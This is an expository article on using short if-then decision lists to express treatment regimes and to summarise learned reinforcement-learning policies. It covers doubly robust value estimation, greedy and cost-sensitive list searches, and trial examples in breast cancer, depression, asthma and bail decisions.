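# Turning a learned policy into a short if-then list that an expert can check, and what the list loses

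## Policies, treatment regimes and decision lists

A decision list is an ordered list of if-then clauses in which the first clause whose condition holds determines what to do. Computer scientists named the form in the 1980s, when they used it to represent classifiers, and statisticians later adopted it to write rules for treating patients. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, also use ordered rules to summarise what a trained neural network does. A doctor or an engineer can read a short list and object to a specific line, whereas nobody can review a network's behaviour by reading its weights, which may number in the millions.

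### States, actions and returns

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The state is whatever the decision-maker can observe when choosing, such as the position and speed of a machine, or a patient's age, test results and past treatments. Each action brings a reward, a number that scores the immediate result, and leads to a new state, which usually depends partly on chance. The return of a policy is the expected total reward of following it.

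In an invented example, a patient with severe pain visits a clinic twice. At the first visit, the doctor can prescribe a drug, which gives 4 points of immediate relief, or exercise, which gives 2. The pain has a 20% chance of being mild by the second visit after the drug, and an 80% chance after exercise. Under the clinic's policy for the second visit, patients who arrive with mild pain gain 10 more points on average, and those with severe pain gain 5 more. The clinic's policy for the first visit is to prescribe the drug.

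The Q-function is the expected return of taking a given action in a given state and following a stated policy afterwards. For the first visit it has two values:

- Q(severe, drug) = 4 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10
- Q(severe, exercise) = 2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's own choice in that state, so exercise has an advantage of 11 − 10 = 1. The drug is the policy's own choice, so its advantage is 0. If we counted only relief after the first visit, the drug would be better by 2 points.

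The value of a treatment depends on the policy followed afterwards. Suppose the clinic improves its second visit, so that patients who arrive with severe pain now gain 9 points instead of 5. The drug is then worth 4 + 2 + 7.2 = 13.2 and exercise 2 + 8 + 1.8 = 11.8, so their ranking reverses even though the first visit has not changed. Statisticians usually assume that later treatment follows the best possible policy. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026), for example, defines the Q-function with the optimal regime in force at all later stages. It also uses a contrast function, which compares a treatment with a fixed reference treatment. This function is closely related to the advantage but has a different baseline.

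### Treatment regimes and the trials behind them

A treatment regime is a policy for treating patients, with one decision rule for each stage of care, meaning each point at which someone has to choose a treatment. *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2015) writes a single-stage regime as a function π from a patient's measurements to one of the available treatments. A regime's return is called its value, R(π) = E{Y\*(π)}, where Y\*(π) is the outcome a patient would have under the treatment that π prescribes, on a scale where higher is better, and E is the average over the whole population. The data contain each patient's outcome only under the treatment actually given, so the value of a new regime has to be estimated.

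When a treatment regime has several stages, each rule uses the patient's history so far, including earlier treatments and the response to them. *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) describes such a regime as "a list of decision rules, one per time interval". This differs from a decision list because a patient goes through every stage of the regime in turn, whereas only one clause of a decision list acts on a given case. A regime can also contain decision lists, and *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2016) builds regimes with a separate one at each stage.

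Evidence about later stages of treatment is hard to obtain. In ordinary care, doctors choose the second treatment based on how the first one went, so the patients who receive the stronger option tend to be those who were doing badly. A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, deals with this by randomising some or all participants again at each stage. *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects* credits the design to Murphy, who built on work by Lavori and Dawson. Its examples include the CATIE trial in schizophrenia and the STAR\*D trial in depression.

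Norwood, Davidian and Laber (2024), in *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials*, describe a two-stage trial of this type for people with cancer pain. The investigators first randomised participants to either five sessions or one session of training in coping with pain. They then classed those whose pain score had fallen by 30% as responders, and randomised everyone again between two follow-up options, which depended on the first assignment and on the response. With two choices of first treatment, two of follow-up for responders and two for non-responders, the trial contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete regimes. One of them begins with five sessions and then follows a very short decision list: if the patient responds, stop; otherwise, move to a more intensive programme.

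Repeated randomisation leaves few participants on each complete regime. In an example from *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing trial designs for digital interventions, 400 people are split evenly between two first options, and half fail to respond. Only the non-responders are randomised again, which leaves 100 of them in each arm and about 50 on each second option, so the data on any one complete regime come from about 150 people. Investigators typically estimate an optimal regime only as a secondary, exploratory analysis, partly because it is complicated to size a trial for that purpose, as Zhang and colleagues note. The estimate is a hypothesis for clinicians to criticise and later studies to test, and this is the main argument for writing it in a form that clinicians can read. The argument is weaker where a policy goes straight into use and only its performance matters.

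### How to read a decision list

One of the earliest examples in medicine comes from Gail and Simon, who in 1985 proposed a rule for breast cancer using data from a trial known as NSABP. Zhang and colleagues present it as a decision list. It turns on a patient's age and on the level of progesterone receptor (PR) in femtomoles, and it decides whether to add the hormonal drug tamoxifen to chemotherapy:

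1. If age is at most 50 and PR is at most 10, give chemotherapy alone.
2. Otherwise, give chemotherapy with tamoxifen.

A 45-year-old woman with a PR level of 5 meets the condition and receives chemotherapy alone. A 45-year-old with a level of 60 does not meet it, nor does a 62-year-old with a level of 5, so both receive chemotherapy with tamoxifen. The second line is the default clause, which applies to every patient not covered by an earlier clause, so the list gives a treatment for every patient, as a policy must.

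With more than one condition, order begins to matter. The 2015 paper by Zhang and colleagues includes a list, estimated from trial data, for patients with chronic depression:

1. If the somatic anxiety score is above 1 and the retardation score (slowed movement and thought) is above 2, give the antidepressant nefazodone.
2. Otherwise, if the Hamilton anxiety score is above 23 and the sleep disturbance score is above 2, give psychotherapy.
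3. Otherwise, give both.

A patient with high scores on all four scales meets the conditions of both clauses, but receives nefazodone because clause 1 comes first. Clause 2 therefore assigns psychotherapy only to patients with a Hamilton score above 23 and a sleep score above 2 who also have a somatic anxiety score of at most 1 or a retardation score of at most 2. A reader who read clause 2 alone as "anxious patients who sleep badly get psychotherapy" would be wrong about the patient with four high scores. Swapping the first two clauses would move that patient from nefazodone to psychotherapy without changing any condition or treatment in the list.

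In general, a clause applies only where its own condition is true and the conditions of all earlier clauses are false. If c₁, c₂, … are the conditions, clause j governs the region

R_j = {cases where c_j holds and none of c₁, …, c_{j−1} holds},

and the default clause governs whatever is left. The regions never overlap, even when the conditions do. The cost for the reader is that later clauses carry more and more unwritten exceptions. The default in the depression list looks like the simplest line, and yet an exact description of the patients it covers needs all four scores.

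The order of the clauses also reduces the number of measurements. A clinic has to take the two measurements in clause 1 for everyone, but it needs the Hamilton and sleep scores only for patients who don't meet that clause's condition. If 40% of patients met it (an invented figure), the average number of measurements per patient would be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2 instead of 4. This reduction matters when a measurement requires a biopsy or an expensive laboratory test.

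Different lists can express the same policy. The breast cancer rule could also be written as "if age is above 50, add tamoxifen; otherwise, if PR is above 10, add tamoxifen; otherwise, give chemotherapy alone." This version has one more clause, but each clause tests a single variable, and the PR level is not needed for women over 50. A list's length therefore depends partly on how the policy is written. It also depends on how clauses are counted. The 2015 paper leaves out the default, which gives the original Gail and Simon rule a length of one, while the 2016 paper includes it, which would make the length two.

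A clause could contain any condition, including one that nobody could follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit each clause in both papers to thresholds on at most two variables. They prefer "age at most 50" to a cut-off on a weighted sum of age and receptor level because, they say, clinicians see simple thresholds more often in practice. The 2015 paper presents this as a belief and reports no experiment to support it.

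### From Boolean functions to policies

Gail and Simon's rule predates the term "decision list". Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined the form for functions of true-or-false attributes. A list is a sequence of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (f_r, v_r), in which each f is a conjunction such as "x₁ is true and x₃ is false", each v is 0 or 1, and the last f is always true. The output is the v paired with the first f that holds. Rivest suggested reading a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early and the general pattern late. A decision list has a simpler structure than a decision tree because a "yes" always determines the output, whereas in a tree it may lead to another question, but each test in a list may be more complicated.

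Rivest was more concerned with learning than with readability. The paper's main result is that if each condition contains at most a fixed number of attributes, an algorithm can find a list that agrees with a given set of examples, whenever one exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Such lists can also express more than decision trees of the corresponding depth, which is relevant to how many clauses a summary needs.

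Machine learning researchers then used lists as classifiers and soon met the difficulty that the depression example illustrates. *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules* (Segal and Etzioni, 1994) points out that the programs AQ and CN2 learned their rules one at a time, while the accuracy of the list depended on how the rules overlapped, so nobody could judge a rule without considering the others. *The Decision List Machine* (Sokolova, Marchand and colleagues, 2002) added an explicit trade-off between a list's accuracy and its complexity.

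Medical researchers had meanwhile been using if-then lists to display regimes obtained by other means. Zhang and colleagues (2015) instead estimated the list directly, by searching among lists for one with a high value, and the 2016 paper extended the idea to several stages. Kosorok, Freeman and Leete (2021) have since devoted part of a lecture to the approach in *Precision Medicine*, and Wang and Tom name list-based rules as one way to ease the tension between accurate prediction and interpretability.

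### Teacher and student

Reinforcement learning researchers usually start instead with a trained policy that already works. They call this policy the teacher, and the list or tree they fit to imitate it the student. Fitting the student to the teacher's decisions is called distillation. Researchers collect states, record the teacher's action in each, and look for a short list that reproduces those actions. This requires no new rewards or patient outcomes, because the teacher gives an action for any state.

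The same two steps occur in medicine, with weaker teacher models. In *Explainable AI enables clinical trial patient selection to retrospectively improve treatment effects*, a study of schizophrenia trials, the investigators first fitted a regression that predicted each patient's score under both the treatment given and the alternative. They labelled patients as suited to the treatment or not, according to whether the difference between the two predictions passed a threshold, and then fitted a decision list to the labels. The regression accounted for 58% of the variance in the observed scores of the same patients used to fit it. Even a list that reproduced every label would repeat the regression's errors, so the teacher's quality needs to be tested separately from the list's agreement with it.

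A student can also serve purely as an explanation. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, an analysis of trials in a form of heart failure, approximates a model with dozens of coefficients by a tree at most three splits deep, which therefore has at most eight end points. The investigators kept the variables in their ordinary units, so that a split reads "BUN ≤ 37.5 mg/dL" (a blood test of kidney function), and they did not mean the tree to replace the larger model. If a hospital or a factory uses the list to make decisions, the list should be judged by how well it performs, and the original model could be set aside. A list that only describes a model still in use misinforms the reader about every state in which the two choose different actions.

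These questions need separate measures. Fidelity is the share of states, under a stated distribution, in which student and teacher choose the same action. The return gap is the teacher's return minus the student's, so it is negative if the student does better. High fidelity does not guarantee a small gap, because a single wrong action can matter a great deal. In the clinic example, a wrong choice at the first visit lowers the return by 1 point, but in another task one wrong action might wreck a machine. The distribution must be stated for fidelity because different policies lead to different states. A policy's visitation distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy chooses the actions. A student that departs from its teacher early may reach states that the teacher rarely reaches.

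For any particular network, it is therefore an open question how short the list can be, how much of the network's behaviour it loses at that length, and which of the network's faults an expert could find by reading it.

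## Estimating a list for a single treatment decision

Zhang and colleagues designed their 2015 estimator for data in which each patient received one treatment and had one outcome. It estimates how well patients would do under any given list and searches for the list with the highest estimate. The search uses patients' outcomes, so it needs no teacher, although a regression model helps make the estimates more precise.

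### Estimating the value of a list

The data record each patient's measurements X, treatment A and outcome Y. A list will often prescribe a treatment that a patient did not receive, so estimating its value requires three assumptions:

1. Consistency: a patient's recorded outcome is the one that the treatment actually received would produce, Y = Y\*(A).
2. No unmeasured confounders: among patients with the same measurements, the treatment they received is unrelated to how well they would do under each option.
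3. Positivity: whatever their measurements, patients have at least some minimum probability δ > 0 of receiving each treatment.

Randomisation makes the second assumption true. It can fail in records of ordinary care, for instance if doctors consider a patient's frailty when choosing treatment but don't record it, and analysts cannot detect the failure from the data.

The formula uses two working models. The first, ω(x, a), is the probability that a patient with measurements x receives treatment a. In a trial this is simply the share of patients assigned to a, and otherwise it comes from a logistic regression. The second, μ(x, a), is a regression's prediction of the outcome. Together they give each patient a score for each treatment:

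- if the patient received a, the score is μ(x, a) + [Y − μ(x, a)] / ω(x, a);
- if not, the score is μ(x, a).

The estimated value of a list is the average, over all patients, of each patient's score for the treatment the list prescribes. In an invented trial, half the patients receive a drug and half therapy. The list to evaluate is "if age is above 60, give therapy; otherwise, give the drug".

| Age | Received | Outcome | List prescribes | Predicted outcome under the list | Score |
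|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | therapy | 8 | therapy | 6 | 6 + (8 − 6)/0.5 = 10 |
| 65 | drug | 3 | therapy | 7 | 7 |
| 40 | drug | 5 | drug | 6 | 6 + (5 − 6)/0.5 = 4 |
| 50 | therapy | 4 | drug | 5 | 5 |

The estimated value is (10 + 7 + 4 + 5)/4 = 6.5. The patients aged 65 and 50 did not receive the treatment the list prescribes, so the formula uses only the regression's predictions for them. For the other two patients, it adds a correction for the regression's error. Dividing by 0.5 doubles these corrections so that they also cover similar patients who received the other treatment.

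The estimate remains correct on average if one of the two models is wrong. Suppose that, among patients of one kind, therapy truly gives an average outcome of 8, and half of them received it. If the regression wrongly predicts 3, those who did not receive therapy score 3, and those who did score 3 + (8 − 3)/0.5 = 13 on average. The overall average is 8, which is right. If the regression is right but the probability is wrong, say 0.25, the corrections average zero and the answer is again 8. With both mistakes at once, the two groups average 3 and 23, and the estimate is 13. In general, if p is the true probability and m the true average outcome, the error is

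(1 − p/ω)(μ − m),

which is zero whenever either model is right. Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust. In a randomised trial the probabilities are known, so even a poor regression does no lasting harm, although a good one makes the estimate less variable.

This guarantee applies to a list chosen in advance. When a search picks the list with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, because the search favors lists that happened to do well in this data. Zhang and colleagues correct this bias by repeating the whole search on randomly reweighted copies of the data.

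### Searching for the best list

Each condition takes one of ten forms. It can compare a single variable with a cut-off ("at most" or "above"), or join two such comparisons with "and" or "or". The cut-offs come from a finite set for each variable, which investigators can base on clinical guidelines or on percentiles of the data. Even so, 50 variables with ten cut-offs each allow 981,000 different conditions, and nearly 10¹⁸ sequences of three. No computer could try them all, so the algorithm is greedy, meaning that it adds the best available clause at each step and does not revise it later:

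1. Find the treatment with the highest estimated value if everyone receives it. This is a list of length zero.
2. Try every condition with every pair of treatments, one for patients who meet the condition and one for the rest, and take the combination with the highest value.
3. Keep the new clause only if it raises the value by more than 1.645 standard errors, which corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level.
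4. Write the resulting list in two ways, once with the condition and once with its negation. For each version, freeze the clauses so far and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the patients who are left over.
5. When every branch has failed the test or reached ten clauses, choose the finished list with the highest value.

The fourth step is needed because a new clause can only divide patients whom the earlier clauses have not covered. "If age is at most 50, give the drug; otherwise, give therapy" prescribes the same treatments as "if age is above 50, give therapy; otherwise, give the drug". But a clause added to the first list can only divide the older patients, while a clause added to the second can only divide the younger ones.

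Zhang and colleagues illustrate the search with a run on made-up numbers. The best single treatment has a value of 10.

| Clauses already fixed | Value so far | Best value with one more clause | Gain | Gain needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 15 | 5 | 3.3 | keep |
| clause 1 | 15 | 16 | 1 | 2.5 | stop |
| clause 1 negated | 15 | 18 | 3 | 2.3 | keep |
| clause 1 negated, clause 2 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 2.8 | stop |
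| clause 1 negated, clause 2 negated | 18 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | stop |

The search returns the two-clause list with a value of 18. Without the negated version, it would have stopped at a value of 15. It rejects the lists with values of 20 and 20.5 because the gains are too small relative to their uncertainty.

The algorithm calculates each patient's scores only once, then compares lists by adding them up. For a fixed maximum length, the running time grows with the number of patients and the square of the number of variables, as in ordinary least-squares regression. No list in the simulations or the real trials reached the maximum of ten clauses.

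The test in step 3 is more lenient than its 5% level suggests. Its standard error is calculated as if the new clause had been chosen in advance, but the clause is the best of perhaps a million candidates, and the best of many useless clauses will often look useful. The 2015 paper describes the standard error as crude but good enough for deciding when to stop. In the simulations, moving the level from 10% to 1% changed the recommended treatment for at most 9% of patients on average. But in one simulation with yes-or-no outcomes, the lists included an average of 1.6 of the eight variables that had no bearing on the choice of treatment. A greedy search can also choose a first clause that rules out the best list, a problem that the group's later estimator fixes.

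### Choosing the version that needs the fewest measurements

After the search chooses a policy, the method looks for the equivalent list that needs the fewest measurements per patient on average. For example, one version of Gail and Simon's breast cancer rule uses age and progesterone receptor level for every patient, while another needs the receptor level only for women aged 50 or under. If 60% of patients were over 50 (an invented figure), the first version would take 2 measurements per patient and the second would average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4.

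To find the version of the estimated list that requires measuring the fewest variables per patient on average, the algorithm breaks the list into its individual comparisons, such as "age at most 50". It builds other lists from these comparisons, with at most two per clause, and keeps those that assign every patient in the data the same treatment as the estimated list does. It abandons a partial list as soon as that list can no longer beat the best one found so far. The search took less than a second on average in the simulations. A clinic could minimize the price or risk of the measurements instead of their number.

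Two versions that agree on every patient in the data could still differ for a combination of measurements not found in the data. The cheapest version is also not necessarily the easiest to read, because the limits on clauses are the only measure of clarity in the search and the rewriting.

### Simulated trials

Zhang and colleagues simulated trials in seven settings, each with 10 or 50 patient variables and treatment assigned at random. They generated 1,000 data sets per setting. Each data set had 500 patients when there were two treatments and a continuous outcome, and up to 1,500 otherwise. They measured the value of each estimated regime on a million new simulated patients. The main comparison was with a form of Q-learning, which for a single decision means fitting a regression for the outcome and prescribing the treatment with the highest predicted outcome. They used a linear regression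 with a penalty (the LASSO) that sets some coefficients to zero. The results for continuous outcomes and 10 variables were as follows.

| Setting | Form of the best policy | Value: list | Value: regression | Variables used: list | Variables used: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | decision list | 2.78 | 2.53 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| II | weighted sum of 2 variables | 2.70 | 2.80 | 1.6 | 9.0 |
| III | curved boundary | 2.59 | 2.54 | 1.7 | 9.1 |
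| IV | weighted sum of 4 variables | 2.89 | 3.37 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| V | decision list, 3 treatments | 2.90 | 2.67 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| VI | non-linear, 3 treatments | 3.98 | 3.46 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| VII | weighted sums, 3 treatments | 3.22 | 3.75 | 2.6 | 9.7 |

The raw values are easier to judge against the best possible policy and the best policy that treats everyone the same. In setting I, the second treatment raises the outcome by 2 points for patients with x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ > −0.6 and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. The best possible value is therefore about 2.80, and giving everyone the better single treatment would achieve 2.20. The list obtains nearly all of the available benefit from tailoring treatment, and the regression obtains a little over half. In setting IV, the second treatment changes the outcome by x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄. The best possible value is 3.37, which the regression reaches,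 and a single treatment for everyone would give 2.00. The list obtains only about 65% of the benefit, because a few thresholds approximate a sum of four variables poorly.

The list's win over Q-learning in setting I also demonstrates double robustness. Both methods used the same type of linear regression, which has the wrong form for this setting. Q-learning chose treatments directly from the faulty predictions, whereas the list's value formula used the observed outcomes to correct them.

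The difference in the number of variables depends partly on which method the list is compared with. A regression tuned to predict outcomes keeps variables that affect everyone's health equally, even though they don't help to choose a treatment. The modified covariate approach, tested in the same simulations, models only the difference between two treatments. In setting II it matched the regression's value of 2.80 with 5.1 variables instead of 9.0. *Variable selection for estimating optimal treatment regimes with multiple treatments* also combines doubly robust estimation with a penalty that removes variables irrelevant to the choice. Short lists are therefore one of several ways to reduce how much must be measured, and their more distinctive advantage is that a clinician can follow them without arithmetic.

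### Breast cancer and chronic depression

The breast cancer analysis used 1,164 patients from the NSABP trial, and the outcome was survival for three years without the disease returning. From five candidate variables, the search selected age and progesterone receptor level, the two that Gail and Simon had chosen by clinical judgement. The new list recommended the same treatment as their rule for 92% of the patients, and the same treatment as a logistic regression using all five variables for 86%.

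Zhang and colleagues compared the list with the regression by fitting both on a random 80% of patients and evaluating them on the other 20%, repeating this 100 times. Estimated survival was 0.65 under the list and 0.66 under the regression, so the two could disagree about one patient in seven with almost no difference in average survival. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference. It also does not estimate survival if everyone were prescribed chemotherapy with tamoxifen, so it is unclear whether either regime improves on giving everyone the same treatment.

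That omission is more serious in the depression trial, where the list chooses among nefazodone, psychotherapy and their combination. According to *A Sequential Significance Test for Treatment by Covariate Interactions* (2019), the investigators randomised 681 patients to 12 weeks of one of the three options. The combination was significantly better on average than either treatment alone. Zhang and colleagues estimated the list from the 647 patients with complete data on 50 variables. The list uses 4 of those variables, and the regression uses 24. In the same kind of repeated test, the average score on the Hamilton depression scale, where lower is better, was 12.9 under the list and 11.8 under the regression. They conclude that the list is far more parsimonious "with high quality".

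The difference of 1.1 points is small by clinical standards. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012), which analyses data from the same trial, treats 4 points as a clinically meaningful difference. The list therefore loses little if the regression is the right comparison.

The obvious alternative is to prescribe the combination to everyone, which is a list of length zero and needs no measurements. The paper doesn't report a score for this policy, but other analyses of the trial suggest that it would be hard to improve on. In *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, Qian and Murphy (2011) applied a sparse regression method that recommended the combination to every patient. *Augmented Outcome-weighted Learning for Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2017) compared several estimators on the same 647 patients and found that they performed similarly whenever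 the combination was one of the two options.

Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, found no significant benefit from personalising treatment in this trial. Their test repeatedly splits the data, learns a personalised policy and a best single treatment on one part, and estimates the difference in outcomes on another. A simpler analysis with a single random split would have found a significant benefit in 8% of splits, so it could have misled an investigator. The non-significant result does not rule out a small benefit, but it does not support a list that withholds the combination from some patients.

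There is also reason to doubt the list's variables. *A Sequential Significance Test for Treatment by Covariate Interactions* looked for variables that alter the combination's advantage over each single treatment. It found past psychotherapy, alcohol problems, panic disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, none of which the list uses. The 2015 paper gives a clinical rationale for its list, for instance that patients with marked physical anxiety and slowed thinking may gain little from psychotherapy. But a plausible explanation is easy to find after the fact, and clinicians' acceptance of this one does not confirm the clause. "High quality" therefore overstates the merits of the depression list, which comes close to a more complicated regime, because neither has been shown to beat the simplest one.

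A better argument for the list is that the combination costs more and is more burdensome for patients, so some might reasonably accept slightly worse symptoms to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues give this as their reason for studying the trial, but their estimator maximises the symptom outcome alone and does not account for treatment cost.

### Putting a price on tests and treatments

Lakkaraju and Rudin (2017), in *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes*, include these costs in the quantity that the search maximises. Their preprint, *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes* (2016), defines it as

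λ₁ × (average outcome) − λ₂ × (average cost of tests) − λ₃ × (average cost of treatment),

where the λs are weights and the average outcome comes from the same doubly robust formula. The 2015 method minimises measurements only among lists that prescribe identical treatments, so it never trades health for savings. With the weighted objective, a list can win by being a little worse for patients and much cheaper. A clause can join any number of comparisons with "and", provided that the combination is common in the data.

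Finding the best list under this objective is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Lakkaraju and Rudin treat building a list as a sequential decision problem. The state records which patients already have a treatment and which tests each patient has needed so far. An action adds a clause or ends the list with a default, and the reward is the resulting change in the objective. They search with UCT, which builds many sequences of actions, returning often to promising ones while still trying neglected ones. Unlike a greedy search, it can go back and replace the first clause. To save time, the search computes the best result a partial list could achieve if every remaining patient received the ideal treatment at no cost. It drops the partial list if that result is worse than that of the best complete list so far.

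They tested the method on records of 86,152 bail decisions and 60,048 asthma patients. For asthma, asking about a symptom cost 1 unit, a spirometry test 4 and a methacholine test 6. Quick-relief drugs cost 10 and controller drugs 15. An outcome scored 100 if the patient had no attack for at least four months and 0 if one came within two weeks.

| | Asthma: new method | Asthma: 2015 estimator | Bail: new method | Bail: 2015 estimator |
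|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 74.4 | 71.9 | 79.2 | 77.6 |
| Average cost of tests | 13.9 | 18.6 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Average cost of treatment | 11.8 | 11.8 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| Number of clauses | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

The new lists were better and cheaper on both data sets, but when the investigators removed both cost terms, the average outcome rose to 79.4 for asthma and 81.7 for bail. For asthma patients, including the cost terms lowered the average outcome by 5 points out of 100. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the weights and prices, which people have to choose and which a reader of the finished list does not see.

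The reported outcomes are less reliable than the costs. Where a list prescribed something other than what the person had received, Lakkaraju and Rudin filled in the outcome with their own regression's prediction, without the correction that makes the value formula doubly robust. If the regression is wrong, the comparison may be wrong too, and so may their finding that the lists outperformed the doctors and judges in the data, whose average outcomes were 68.3 and 69.4. The records are also observational, so the assumption of no unmeasured confounders has to hold. A judge may have set bail conditions because of something said in court that the data do not contain, and double robustness does not correct for a missing variable.

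A reader can catch some problems in the bail list without any of these estimates. Its first clause releases a woman without conditions if she faces a minor charge and has no previous offences. A 40-year-old man with the same charge and record doesn't meet that clause, and if he has had five addresses in the past year, the sixth clause imposes conditions on him. A judge or lawyer could notice that difference by following the two cases down the list, and could object to it.

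## Estimating lists for a sequence of decisions

The 2015 estimator handles a single treatment decision. Its value formula does not extend easily to several, because it relies on patients whose treatment matched the list, and few patients match a regime at every stage. If a trial assigns one of two treatments at random at each of ten stages, only about 1 patient in 1,000 will match a given regime throughout. The estimator that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, following their 2016 preprint, uses a flexible regression to predict the outcome of each treatment, then a search to turn the predictions into one list per stage.

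### Working backwards from the last stage

The outcome to maximise is the sum of the results at all stages. The method starts at the end:

1. For the last stage, fit a regression for each treatment that predicts the result from a patient's history so far. Together these give an estimated Q-function, Q̂(x, a).
2. Search for a decision list that does well according to Q̂.
3. Give each patient a new outcome for the stage before. This is the result observed at that stage plus the value that Q̂ predicts if the list chooses the next treatment.
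4. Repeat the process with the new outcomes, one stage earlier each time, until the first stage has a list.

The regression is of a type called kernel ridge regression, which predicts a patient's outcome from those of similar patients who received the same treatment. It measures the similarity of two patients x and z as

K(x, z) = exp{−Σ γⱼ(xⱼ − zⱼ)²},

where the sum runs over the variables and γⱼ controls how much variable j matters. With one variable and γ = 1, patients one unit apart have a similarity of 0.37, and patients two units apart have a similarity of 0.02. With γ = 0, differences in that variable have no effect. The prediction for a new patient is a weighted sum of the similarities to everyone in the data who received the treatment, and a penalty stops the weights from fitting noise. Analysts set γ and the penalty by predicting each patient's outcome from everyone else's. The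 regression can capture curves and interactions that a linear model would miss, but it has one term per patient, so no clinician could read it.

Step 3 carries back the value of the list, even though following Q̂ would give a higher predicted value. To see why, suppose that at the second visit to the pain clinic from the first section, a flexible rule would gain 9 points for patients with severe pain, but a short list would gain only 5. If the analysts carried back the 9, the drug would look better at the first visit, by 13.2 to 11.8. But when the list is used at the second visit, exercise is better, by 11 to 10. The clinic would therefore lose a point if it chose the drug on the assumption that the flexible rule would be used later.

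Working backwards from the last stage has a drawback when the rules must be short. The last-stage list is fitted to the patients who reach that stage in the trial, including many whose earlier treatment the finished regime would not have prescribed. If the list is too short to treat two groups correctly, the search produces one that suits the group that matters more in the trial, but the first-stage list may later put most patients in the other group. A flexible rule can avoid this problem by treating both groups correctly.

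### The price of a clause

The search in step 2 begins with the flexible rule π^Q, which prescribes the treatment with the highest predicted value for each patient. It then replaces this rule piece by piece. To find the first clause, it considers regimes of the form "if x is in region R, give treatment a; otherwise, follow π^Q". Compared with following π^Q for everyone, such a regime lowers the average predicted outcome by

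(1/n) Σ [Q̂(Xᵢ, π^Q(Xᵢ)) − Q̂(Xᵢ, a)],

where the sum covers the patients in R and n is the number of patients in the data. Zhang and colleagues call this quantity "the price paid for interpretability". Each term in the sum is the advantage of the clause's treatment with its sign reversed. The price cannot be negative, because π^Q already picks the best treatment according to Q̂.

A search that minimised the price alone could choose a clause that covers a single patient and repeats what π^Q would have prescribed, since that costs nothing. The criterion therefore includes two complexity penalties, written as bonuses for simple clauses. The search picks the region and treatment that maximise

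(average predicted outcome) + ζ × (share of patients the clause newly covers) + η × (2 − number of variables in the clause).

The setting ζ is the predicted loss the search accepts to cover one more patient. The setting η is the loss, averaged over all patients, that it accepts to use one fewer variable. After fixing a clause, the search applies the same criterion to the patients not yet covered.

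One of the candidates is always "everyone left", which uses no variables. When it is selected, it becomes the default clause and the list ends, so the method needs no separate significance test for stopping. If the list reaches its maximum length first, the default clause gives the remaining patients the best single treatment. Analysts choose ζ and η by cross-validation. They fit lists on part of the data, evaluate them on the rest, and keep the combination with the highest estimated outcome. This selects for performance, so a reader who wants a shorter list has to lower the maximum length.

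This procedure already distils a black-box policy into a list. The kernel policy π^Q is the teacher and the list is the student, which is fitted to the teacher's predicted values as well as its choices. Fitting to the choices alone would penalise every disagreement equally. When the predicted values are used too, a clause can disagree with the teacher for many patients with almost no penalty if the treatments are nearly equivalent for those patients, so a list with low fidelity could still have a small return gap.

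The estimated loss from using a list also depends on the teacher. If Q̂ overstates the benefit of a treatment, that estimate will be wrong too, and a clause that seems to worsen outcomes might actually help patients. The 2015 formula could use observed outcomes to correct a bad regression, whereas the 2018 method relies on the regression being flexible enough to be right. Zhang's thesis, *List-based Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2016), shows that for a single stage the same search also works with doubly robust scores, because it needs only a number for each patient and treatment.

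### A list that needs two cut-offs

The 2015 search assigned one fixed treatment to everyone outside a candidate clause. Zhang and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a small example. A single variable x is spread evenly between −2 and 2, the two treatments are 1 and −1, and the predictions Q̂(x, a) = a·x(x − 1) are exactly right. Treatment −1 is better between 0 and 1, where x(x − 1) is negative, and treatment 1 is better everywhere else.

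Giving everyone treatment 1 yields the average of x² − x, which is 4/3. A quarter of patients have x between 0 and 1, where treatment 1 yields −1/6 on average and treatment −1 yields 1/6. Switching these patients adds 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, so the best policy yields 17/12. A clause cannot test the same variable twice, so a list needs three clauses to express this policy:

1. If x ≤ 0, give 1.
2. Otherwise, if x ≤ 1, give −1.
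3. Otherwise, give 1.

The first cut-off is harmful on its own. Treatment 1 yields 7/3 on average for patients below 0, and treatment −1 yields −1/3 on average for those above, so splitting at 0 yields (7/3 − 1/3)/2 = 1. Giving everyone the same treatment yields 4/3, and no other single split beats that. A search that assigns one treatment to all remaining patients therefore stops immediately and gives everyone the same treatment.

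The 2018 criterion gives a different answer because π^Q determines the remaining patients' treatment while the search chooses the first clause. The comparison below shows the main candidates under illustrative settings of ζ = 0.1 and η = 0.01.

| First clause | Value if π^Q treats the rest | Coverage bonus | Simplicity bonus | Total | Value if the rest get −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| if x ≤ 0.05, give 1 | 1.416 | 0.051 | 0.010 | 1.477 | 1.00 |
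| if x > 0.95, give 1 | 1.416 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 1.452 | −0.92 |
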